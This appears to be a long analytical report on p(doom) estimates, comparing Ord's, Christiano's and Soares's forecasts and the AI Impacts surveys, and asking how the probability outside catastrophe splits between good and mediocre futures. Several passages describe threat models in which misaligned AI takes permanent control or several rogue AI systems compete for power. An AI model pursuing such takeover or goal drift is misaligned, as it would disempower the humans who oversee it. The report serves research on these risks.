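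The remainder may also include worlds that have permanently lost much of their potential. Carlsmith discusses a footnote in which Ord considers measuring humanity's potential by the best future still open to it. On that approach, an existential catastrophe happens when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously possible. Ord left the exact measure to later work. If some event permanently limited humanity to 40% of what it could have achieved, the loss would be enormous, but 40% is hardly a small fraction, so that world would probably go into the remainder as a permanently mediocre one.

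Ord separately guessed that there is about a 1 in 2 chance that no existential catastrophe ever happens and humanity eventually fulfils its potential, according to the May 2020 version of Aird's database. Aird marks this entry as one for which he had read the book himself. By fulfilling its potential, Ord means reaching "something close to the best future open to us", with no deadline. This is close to what this report calls a near-best future, although Ord doesn't specify what percentage of the best possible future would count.

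Humanity can't fulfil its potential if it loses it this century, so Ord's 50% chance that humanity fulfils its potential lies entirely within the 83% chance that it reaches 2120 with that potential intact. In the other 33 percentage points, humanity gets through the century but never comes close to its best future. Ord's two figures therefore imply that humanity has a 60% chance of fulfilling its potential if it gets through the century with that potential intact. Reading his 1 in 6 risk as a 5 in 6 chance of a splendid future overstates his estimate by 33 percentage points.

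We can't tell from the figures what goes wrong in those 33 points. Later catastrophes could account for all of them. With a 1 in 6 risk every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for four centuries is 48%, so three more centuries as dangerous as this one would be enough, even if every world that escaped catastrophe went on to do splendidly. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such a dangerous period could last only a handful of centuries, since humanity will either bring the risks down or succumb to them. At the other extreme, humanity might make itself safe by 2120 and stay safe. Then all 33 points would be worlds that never suffer an existential catastrophe but still fall well short of what was possible.

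In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said the risks had not moved far enough for him to change his heavily rounded estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. On AI, he was encouraged that governments had begun to act and worried by the race between the largest technology companies. He also thought it mattered a great deal that the new language models were not agents by nature, because the scenario in his book concerned agents. He expected people to make powerful agents out of them, and developers have since done this, so the point is less reassuring now. The talk offered no new guess for the chance that humanity fulfils its potential.

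### Christiano's three answers

Ord gave one broad total, but Paul Christiano published several numbers in April 2023, because people kept asking him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was and he thought the question had many versions. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for AI systems that humans build and 7 for still smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period.

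The first two figures, 22% for AI takeover and 20% for mass death, are close, but they share only 11 points. The other 9 points of mass death come from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% combines the 22 points of takeover, those 9 points, and 15 points in which humanity ruins its future some other way during a period of very rapid change. His examples are people driving themselves crazy, setting up a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. That leaves 54 points.

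| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans are still alive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| No takeover, but humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

A headline could accurately give Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what doom means. If it means takeover, the remainder is 78%, and 24 of those 78 points, nearly a third, are for irreversibly bad futures. If it means that most people die, the remainder is 80%, and 26 of those points are for irreversibly bad futures. If it means an irreversible failure of any kind, the remainder is 54% and includes no irreversibly bad futures. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversible failure at 80% to 90%, wrote that he had thought Christiano's figure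 was closer to 20% than to 50%.

The choice of definition makes less difference to people who see few dangers besides takeover. Another reader put takeover at around 30%, and imagined that in about half of those cases many humans would live fairly reasonable lives. This reader was much more sceptical than Christiano that humanity would permanently wreck its future in any other way, and thought the world was robust enough that derailing it would take active effort. On that view, takeover and irreversible failure are almost equally likely, whereas Christiano considers irreversible failure more than twice as likely as takeover. He and this reader broadly agree about takeover but disagree about how well human institutions would cope with rapid change.

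Christiano warned readers to treat all his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring to that figure, still less to the others. If his 46% for an irreversibly bad future moved to 33% or 66% while takeover stayed at 22%, the irreversibly bad share outside takeover would be 11 or 44 points instead of 24. Even with this much uncertainty, his figures show that he thought the share was large.

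His estimates also account for people's efforts to prevent the worst. Asked what would happen without those efforts, he guessed a 50% chance of takeover by systems that humans build, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies would want their products to behave well in any case. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that 35 of the 85 percentage points without such a takeover depend on people trying to prevent it.

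The 46% covers very different worlds. One commenter asked what the non-lethal dystopias look like, noting the enormous difference between George Orwell's *1984* and a world of maximally efficient torture. Christiano does not divide his 15 points between such cases, and an unwise commitment could lead to a much milder outcome than either.

The 54% also contains a mix of outcomes. Another commenter objected to treating a good future and an irreversibly ruined one as the only possibilities, and imagined AI keeping a single immortal dictator in power. Whether that world was irreversibly ruined would depend on one person's psychology. If the dictator ruled cruelly for a thousand years and then gave up power, and humanity did well afterwards, the world would fall within the 54% despite the thousand years of cruelty. Christiano's figure covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the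 54% also includes worlds where people make a permanent mistake later.

### What wider and narrower definitions do

The gap between the probabilities of extinction and doom can be much wider than it was for Christiano. A commenter on his post compared his own estimates with those of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin had given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050, while the commenter gave 60% and 10%. They almost agree on extinction by 2050, which leaves each with a remainder of about 90%. But Buterin's remainder includes at most about 3 points of doom, and the commenter's includes 50. Some of those 50 points may be extinction after 2050, and the rest come from a definition of doom that covers more than extinction.

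Even similar totals can cover different events. Aird's database includes a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median answer was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's 17% covers a longer period and also includes collapse and dystopia. A 2015 estimate by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong includes extinction and unrecoverable collapse but not dystopia. Christiano said in 2019 that failing to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, which he called "kind of a random number". That figure is an expected loss, not the probability of an event, since it could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

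*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate kinds of existential catastrophe. It argues that deaths alone can't measure a catastrophe's severity, because a similar loss may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. It also has a separate branch of probability for gradual, permanent disempowerment without a sudden catastrophe. Subtracting only the probability of sudden catastrophe from 100% would therefore count as survival the worlds where humanity slowly and permanently lost control.

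A narrow definition of doom leaves some bad worlds in the remainder, and a broad definition takes them out. Under either definition, p(doom) doesn't show how the remaining probability divides between better and worse worlds. People can raise their p(doom) by widening the definition, without changing their forecast of the future. The remainder will then look better on average because it no longer includes the worst worlds, but its good worlds will be just as good and as likely as before.

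Even a broad definition of catastrophe can leave a lot out, as one blogger's estimate shows. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, the blogger put p(doom), the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, at 2.6%. The figure comes from five ways to escape, each with a probability that assumes the others have failed. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them well enough, a 70% chance that further research does so if training doesn't, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that the AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone.

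| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 63% |
| Further research aligns them | 18.9% |
| People shut them down after a near miss | 4.9% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 0.6% |
| Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |

The blogger put the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, in the near future, at about 8%. Those worlds have to be subtracted from the first five rows, and many presumably belong to the 82% in which alignment succeeds, since aligned AI can still serve a dictator. Adding this 8% to the original 2.6% gives a broader p(doom) of about 10.6%, about four times the original, and leaves a remainder of 89.4%.

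Yet the blogger thinks that most of the value humanity stands to lose lies in that 89.4%, in futures that avoid catastrophe but turn out much worse than they could have been. Even if the other 10.6% were a total loss, this would be true if the surviving worlds fell short of the best possible future by only a little more than about 12% on average. If some of the disempowered worlds in the 10.6% kept part of their value, a smaller shortfall would be enough.

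## Surveys that ask about the whole range of outcomes

The blogger's argument depends on how good the worlds in that 89.4% are, and few people have tried to estimate this. The largest attempt comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and asks them to divide 100% probability between five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. News reports have mostly repeated the probability for the worst outcome.

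### The question and the people who answered it

The question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI exists once such machines are feasible, even if nobody has put them to work. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to give a probability to each of five kinds of overall impact on humanity in the long run. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) lists the five labels as "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

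Because of the instruction, the answers leave out every world in which HLMI never arrives, and a full forecast would have to include those worlds. The omission could be large, since Carlsmith gave 35% to worlds in which nobody can affordably build the systems he worried about by 2070. The question also sets no deadline, so a respondent might have been thinking of 2050 or 2500.

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 responded. From June to August 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences. Of the 738 who responded, 559 answered the five-way question. In October 2023, it added four more venues and wrote to 18,459 working addresses. It received 2,778 responses (15%) and 2,704 answers to the five-way question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of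 AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

The fourth wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, or 10%. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

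### Taking out the worst outcome

In 2022 the respondents gave an average of 24% to "extremely good", 26% to "on balance good", 18% to "more or less neutral", 17% to "on balance bad" and 14% to "extremely bad". The figures add up to 99% because of rounding. Dividing each of the first four averages by their total, 85%, shows how the respondents split the probability that the outcome isn't extremely bad. The table gives the results for 2022 and 2023, calculated from the averages and medians in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

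| Long-run outcome of HLMI | 2022 average | 2022 average, worst outcome removed | 2023 average | 2023 average, worst outcome removed | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 28% | 23% | 25% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 31% | 29% | 32% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 20% | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | | 9% | | 5% |

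By the 2023 averages, if HLMI arrives and the outcome isn't extremely bad, there is a 25% chance that it is extremely good, a 55% chance that it is moderately good or roughly neutral, and a 20% chance that HLMI has made things worse on balance. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two waves, but each other outcome's share of the remaining probability changed by at most three points.

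Most accounts of these surveys report only the median of 5% for "extremely bad", which means that the researcher in the middle of the range gave that outcome a 5% chance. AI Impacts warns against misreading this as 5% of researchers expecting disaster. The same researchers gave "extremely good" only 23% on average in 2023, with a median of 10%, so the other 95% is not a forecast of a wonderful future.

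The median for the worst outcome also stayed the same while opinion about the rest changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first wave's medians: 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". By 2023 the median for "extremely good" had halved to 10% and the median for "on balance bad" had risen to 15%. Anyone who followed only the figure for doom would have missed this change. The 2023 sample covered more venues, but where Grace and colleagues compared them, the NeurIPS and ICML authors answered much like everyone else.

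Medians need not add up to 100%, so they can't be rescaled the way averages can. The five medians for 2023 add up to 75%. If three people are each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome is 0%.

Researchers became more worried about extinction between the 2023 and 2024 waves. Portfolio reports their answers to a separate question, about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to quartiles that Hanania reproduces. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also focuses on the extinction answers. Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania gives the five-way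 division, so their readers can't tell whether the researchers also became less hopeful. The added probability of extinction could have come from any of the other four outcomes.

### Individual answers behind the averages

Average probabilities can be spread evenly across outcomes even when no individual's are. The 2022 averages would be the same if every researcher had given exactly those five figures, or if about a quarter were certain of an extremely good outcome, a seventh were certain of an extremely bad one, and the rest were each certain of one of the three in between. Telling these cases apart requires the individual answers.

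AI Impacts drew each respondent's answer as a thin column and sorted the columns by the probability given to the worst outcome. The most noticeable change since 2016 was a larger group at the pessimistic end. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. That 9% account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% average.

Most respondents were much less sure. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call this group net optimists, but 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

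A person can give some probability to both extremes without making a two-peaked forecast like Amodei's. Someone who gives the five outcomes 5%, 30%, 35%, 25% and 5%, in order, expects something in the middle. The survey averages limit how many respondents could have made a two-peaked forecast. In 2023, respondents gave the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a combined 32% on average. If a two-peaked forecast is one that gives those two outcomes at least 90%, then at most 36% of respondents could have made one, even if everyone else gave the extremes nothing. The true share must be smaller, because many other people did give the extremes some probability. The same calculation for 2022 gives a limit of 42%. Amodei's way of dividing the future is therefore a minority view among these researchers.

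The average also describes the typical researcher poorly. Half of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely good" 10% or less, so the other half must have given it at least 36% on average for the overall average to reach 23%.

Rescaling the averages gives more influence to people who think ruin is less likely. Suppose one researcher gives 90% to ruin and 10% to a wonderful future, while another gives 50% to a good future and 50% to a neutral one. Their averages are 45% for ruin, 5% for the wonderful future and 25% each for the good and neutral ones. Removing ruin and rescaling gives the wonderful future 9%, even though the first researcher is certain that the future will be wonderful if ruin is avoided. Rescaling each person's answers before averaging them would give the wonderful future 50%.

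The 9% is right if we treat the two researchers as a single forecaster, and the 50% if we want to know what each of them expects survival to be like. The single forecaster would trust the calmer researcher more after learning that humanity had survived. In the actual surveys, the two methods probably differ by only a few percentage points, because few respondents put the chance of ruin near 90%.

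### What the five labels leave open

AI Impacts did not tell respondents what to compare the future with. Its example of the best outcome, rapid growth in human flourishing, suggests a comparison with people's lives today. A researcher who imagines HLMI curing most diseases and making everyone rich would probably call that extremely good. Someone who compares it with everything humanity could have achieved might call the same world mediocre. By that more demanding standard, the 25% average for "extremely good" in 2023 is probably too high an estimate of the flourishing part of the remainder, because some of it would move into the mediocre category and it is hard to see much moving the other way.

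"More or less neutral" is a strange way to describe the effect of machines that can do every human task better and more cheaply. Some respondents may have meant that people will hardly use them, which the definition of HLMI allows. Others may have pictured large gains and losses that roughly cancel out. Still others may have put some probability in the middle because they didn't know what to think. The survey would record the same number in all three cases, but only the first describes a future much like the present.

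In 2022, AI Impacts added questions about extinction, partly to check whether respondents were using the worst label, "extremely bad", for something milder. The medians were 5% and 10%, which AI Impacts took as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" probability referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. The averages fit this reading less well. In 2023, respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment an average probability of 16.2%, or 14.4% in the version limited to the next hundred years. Yet "extremely bad" averaged only 9%, although that question gives extinction as an example and assumes that HLMI will exist.

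The gap may exist because some researchers don't consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad. If they put the missing 7.2 points under "on balance bad", that outcome's 18% includes much of what many people would call existential catastrophe. Taking those points out would cut the "on balance bad" share of the remainder from 20% to 13% and raise the "extremely good" share from 25% to 27%. Alternatively, people who have to fill in five boxes may spread their probability more evenly than people who answer one question about disaster. In that case the gap comes from the format, and nobody can tell which set of answers is closer to what they believe.

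The surveys give some idea of the harms short of extinction that researchers have in mind. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. These scenarios mostly describe troubled worlds. The percentages don't show how likely respondents thought the scenarios were, because, as Grace and colleagues point out about the 2023 answers, a scenario can deserve concern for being probable or for being disastrous.

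### Other polls

Respondents to an earlier expert poll, described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put the chance that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. The corresponding averages in the AI Impacts surveys were similar, at 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. All three figures are several times larger than the 5% usually reported in the news, because they include outcomes that are bad without being catastrophic.

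Some recent expert panels ask how large or how harmful the effects of AI will be, but not how good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Such a technology could leave people much better or much worse off.

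In late 2025, researchers at MIT assembled a panel of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. They also spread their probability over the middle of the scale, which IDM interprets as uncertainty about how severe the harm would be. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation, which is a low threshold by the standards of p(doom). Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial test. Civilisation would survive most such events, so the panel's answers mainly concern troubled worlds rather than doom.

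A small online poll of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, asked how bad a future must be to count as doom. It ranked scenarios from worst to best. Extinction and a future in which AI keeps a thousand people alive in a space station were near the bottom. In a higher scenario, AI takes control without bloodshed and human welfare rises quickly. In the top one, everyone becomes much better off but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count losing power to AI as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life if AI becomes as capable as people, and their median was 15%. The median for losing power to AI without mass death was also 15%.

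Under the definition most respondents chose, the typical p(doom) was 15%, and the remaining 85% included a substantial chance of living under AI rule. The poll had too few volunteers to support reliable conclusions about effective altruists as a group.

### How much the researchers know

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had published at the leading venues in their field, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. They know how the technology works and how fast it has been improving, but the five-way question is about the long-run fate of humanity, which depends just as much on politics, economics and war. Judging whether a future is good also requires a view about what matters, which training in machine learning doesn't provide. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical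 factors, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly.

Wording has greatly affected their answers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. In the 2024 wave the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues also cite a related experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts used only one wording for the five-way question, so nobody knows how much different labels would change the division.

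AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the most common complaint about the surveys, that worried researchers are more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents could earn $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about a tenth said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about that impact, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure, but weaker evidence about the averages, which a small group with extreme views can move. The FAQ doesn't test the other four outcomes in the same way.

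Other biases may make the results too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are hopeful about their field. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Neither group has a track record that would show which is right. The AI Impacts sample also misses some of the best-informed people, because the companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits.

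Grace argues in the FAQ that the answers are still worth having. People have often claimed that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Policymakers also have to act on somebody's guesses, and those of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis, not acting on the exact figures. The rescaled numbers should be treated the same way. They are good evidence that most AI researchers do not see ruin and a wonderful future as the only possibilities. But the 25% chance of an extremely good outcome is an average of guesses about an undefined label, and any calculation that depends on it should also be tried with 10% and 40%.

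## Whether advanced AI leaves room for outcomes in between

On average, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about two-thirds of their probability to outcomes between the best and the worst. Some people who have thought about superintelligence for much longer believe that such outcomes hardly exist. They think Amodei's split into very good and very bad has roughly the right shape, although many of them would put far more probability on the bad side. Nate Soares set out this view in unusual detail in a 2022 essay, which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from an earlier draft. The essay gives odds for how good the future will be under different circumstances.

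### Soares's seven outcomes

Soares and Bensinger sort futures by what happens to the part of the universe that humanity could reach. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A weak utopia falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary humans. A "pretty good" future is worse than a weak utopia but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Two "meh" outcomes rank below that but are no worse than an empty universe. One contains a great deal of conscious experience and the other little or none. A weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and a strong dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

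These are demanding categories. If ten billion people lived comfortably on Earth for a very long time but never left it, the outcome would probably count as "meh" because nearly all of the reachable universe would stay empty.

Soares then gave odds for several scenarios. In one, people solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what humanity would ideally want. In another, they build a superintelligence that aims at something else. In a third, they somehow never build one. His odds for the third scenario were 1:5:7:5:14:1 across the first six outcomes. He thought a strong dystopia had almost no chance in any of the scenarios. The table converts his odds into percentages.

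| Outcome | Superintelligence fully aimed at our ideals | Misaligned superintelligence | Humans never build it | Humans never build it, and no aliens interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | nearly 100% | about 0% | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | about 0% | about 0% | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good | about 0% | about 0% | 21% | 3% |
| Meh, with much conscious experience | about 0% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
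| Meh, with little or none | about 0% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | about 0% | about 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Aliens appear in the table because Soares expects humanity to meet some eventually. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower humans who had no superintelligence, and a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would. Humans keep control in only 20% of the worlds in the fourth column. Those worlds contribute about half a percentage point to the column's 21% chance of a "pretty good" future, and aliens contribute almost all the rest.

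Soares doesn't think the third scenario is plausible, and included it to explain why giving up superintelligence forever would be a disaster. His forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the first two columns, which give the middle outcomes almost no probability. Suppose someone accepts his odds within each scenario and gives 65% to misaligned superintelligence, 30% to a fully aligned one, and 5% to humans never building it. A weak utopia or a "pretty good" future then has a combined chance of about 2%. If this person's p(doom) is 65%, strong utopia makes up about 86% of the remainder, so treating all of the remainder as near-utopia is only a small mistake on this view.

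Soares called the figures rough, unstable and off the cuff, and expected to find some of them inconsistent if he thought about them longer.

### Why superintelligence might empty the middle

The argument begins with how effectively a superintelligence could bring about whatever it aims at. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary machine that doesn't think. It takes a random series of actions, checks whether a chosen result has followed, and if not, resets time and tries another series. If the chosen result is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that remains is one in which something builds paperclip factories and defends them against anyone who interferes. A real superintelligence would plan instead of trying actions at random. The example is meant to show that a process can steer the world very precisely without being conscious or caring about anyone.

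If a system that powerful aims at exactly what people would want on reflection, very little can stop it from achieving nearly all of it. Otherwise, the result depends on how far its goals overlap with human values. Soares expects almost no overlap. People value many separate things, and a goal that leaves some of them out can lose most of the future's value. He thinks humans came to care about strangers through an unusual evolutionary history, and that training an AI to be as capable as possible is unlikely to produce that concern. Other evolved species would share more of that history than an AI would, so he expects most alien civilisations to produce "pretty good" or "meh" futures.

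His 1:9 split between the two "meh" outcomes reflects doubt that superintelligent systems would be conscious. He gave a probability of about 90% that fewer than 1% of such systems would be conscious if people produced hundreds of unrelated ones. He wrote that this figure might be too extreme.

One reader thought he had underrated the dystopias. Developers often train AI to predict human behaviour, or to pursue other aims that mean something to people but aren't what they really value. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it, so a powerful system might fill the universe with distorted versions of human concerns. The reader gave misaligned superintelligence a 30% chance of producing a weak dystopia, a 60% chance of an unconscious "meh" and a 10% chance of a conscious "meh". A reply pointed out that, of the arrangements of matter that bear some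 relation to predicting humans, far more are unconscious than conscious. The two disagreed about how bad the bad peak is, but neither moved any probability towards a weak utopia or a "pretty good" future, and the reader's reasoning implies that a partial overlap with human values could be worse than none.

### Partial alignment is missing from the table

Another commenter objected that the scenarios had their answers built in. The commenter wrote that asking how a fully aligned superintelligence would turn out is asking how likely a good outcome is from "a machine that creates good outcomes". Someone replying largely agreed about the aligned case, where they expected disagreements to be about the meaning of words such as "ideally" and "good", but defended the row as a baseline for comparison. They saw the misaligned case as different because people can disagree a great deal about how bad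 that outcome would be.

The same reply used "misaligned" to mean that people weren't good enough at alignment to make the AI do exactly what they wanted, so it took permanent control and did something else, which might be quite close to what they wanted or wildly different. On this reading, a near miss belongs in the misaligned column, where every outcome better than "meh" has less than a 0.5% chance. The essay supports this strong claim mainly by arguing that near misses are unlikely. In a separate discussion, one person suggested that an imperfectly aligned AI could still be valuable and helpful. The answer was that many outcomes short of the ideal would be pretty great, but that most imperfectly aligned systems would still turn on people.

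The scenarios also leave out several possibilities. An AI might be good enough for limited tasks and never take control. It might faithfully serve one company or government, whereas "what we'd ideally want" assumes that "we" means everyone. Several powerful systems might keep one another in check. Soares's odds don't cover these cases, so his table shows only that the middle is empty if superintelligence arrives in one of two forms.

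Forecasters who put most of their probability on very good and very bad outcomes can reply that the worlds in between don't last. In a discussion of a post by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, one commenter claimed that humanity gets an aligned-AI utopia or almost certainly dies, with nothing stable in between. Another, less sure, suggested that a slightly flawed AI with a slightly flawed way of correcting itself might stay near utopia without ever reaching it, if mistakes became easier to correct the further it strayed.

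The first commenter answered that a society's future depends on its spare capacity, the time and resources left over after it has secured its survival. A society with some to spare can slowly improve until it reaches the better utopia, while one without enough to survive will eventually die out. Having exactly enough to survive but never enough to improve would be a strange coincidence. This is a good argument against the possibility that a society stays stuck through bad luck, but a weaker one against the possibility that its rulers use spare resources to keep things as they are.

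Some of the disagreement also comes from forecasters considering different time spans. Suppose an in-between world has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently very good or very bad. About 37% of such worlds would still be in between after a century, and fewer than 1% after five centuries. Someone forecasting the next hundred years should then expect plenty of in-between worlds, while someone forecasting the fate of the galaxy could reasonably ignore them.

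### Slow progress and many bargaining parties

An in-between world could arise because nobody gains enough power to impose an ideal world or a ruined one. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an essay that sketches its author's forecast as a curve, argues for this possibility. It describes a simplified version of the two-peaked story, common on internet forums about AI, in which one incredibly powerful AI arrives and either everyone dies or the world becomes close to a utopia. If that were right, p(doom) and a date would summarise the whole future. The author instead expects the future to be a compromise between many parties, more like the present.

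In this scenario, weaker AI systems arrive first and spread through the economy, so they have already changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before anyone builds an AI that could design useful nanotechnology. Abilities also develop unevenly. An AI could be a superhuman mathematician without being a superhuman general or politician, so no single system has everything it would need to take over. Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but nobody attempts the most ambitious version, coherent extrapolated volition, which is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. People then find it easier to trade with AI systems than pessimists expect. The result is a world with many good things and no overall plan.

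Such a world would last as long as no party could overpower the others, and forecasters who expect an outcome near one extreme or the other doubt that this balance would hold. Soares expects a race towards superintelligence. AI is software that people can copy or steal, and the most promising way he had heard of to stop it spreading was to use one of the first powerful systems to restrict the rest. If that worked, whoever controlled the system could overrule everyone else, which would end the balance. Other writers point out that many AI systems with different motives could go rogue separately, compete and trade among themselves, and hold all the power between them, so a balance of power would protect humanity only if humans kept a meaningful share of it.

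The modest alignment in this story might not hold either. Some researchers worry that an AI that keeps learning after release will change its own aims. For example, it might conclude that what people mean by "human" also applies to certain artificial minds. A system that was safe at first would then need constant supervision by people who understood it less and less.

The point about trade is easier to assess because Soares makes a related argument in his essay. He expects advanced civilisations that meet in space to trade rather than fight, even if one would happily kill the other, because neither could easily destroy the other. He also guesses that many aliens would trade only grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker. If he is right, trade with AI depends on humans having something to bargain with when the systems become powerful. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*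 suggests giving much more attention to the welfare of AI systems, partly to show that people want to cooperate. That might help with systems that value a reputation for fairness, but it would do little against one that could take what it wanted without losing anything.

### Aligned AI and the decisions that remain

Even if AI does what its makers intend, they still have to decide what to do with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI would raise "grand challenges", decisions that matter a great deal and are hard to reverse, and that many of them won't go well by default. It rejects the "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses AI to solve every other problem.

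The argument depends on rapid technological progress. The paper estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let the population of AI systems grow about 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If they continue until AI contributes as much to research as people do, a century of technological progress could follow in under ten years. The paper predicts less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

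It illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If technology speeds up and people don't, they would experience that century as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions that learn by trial and error over a lifetime would not have time to do so.

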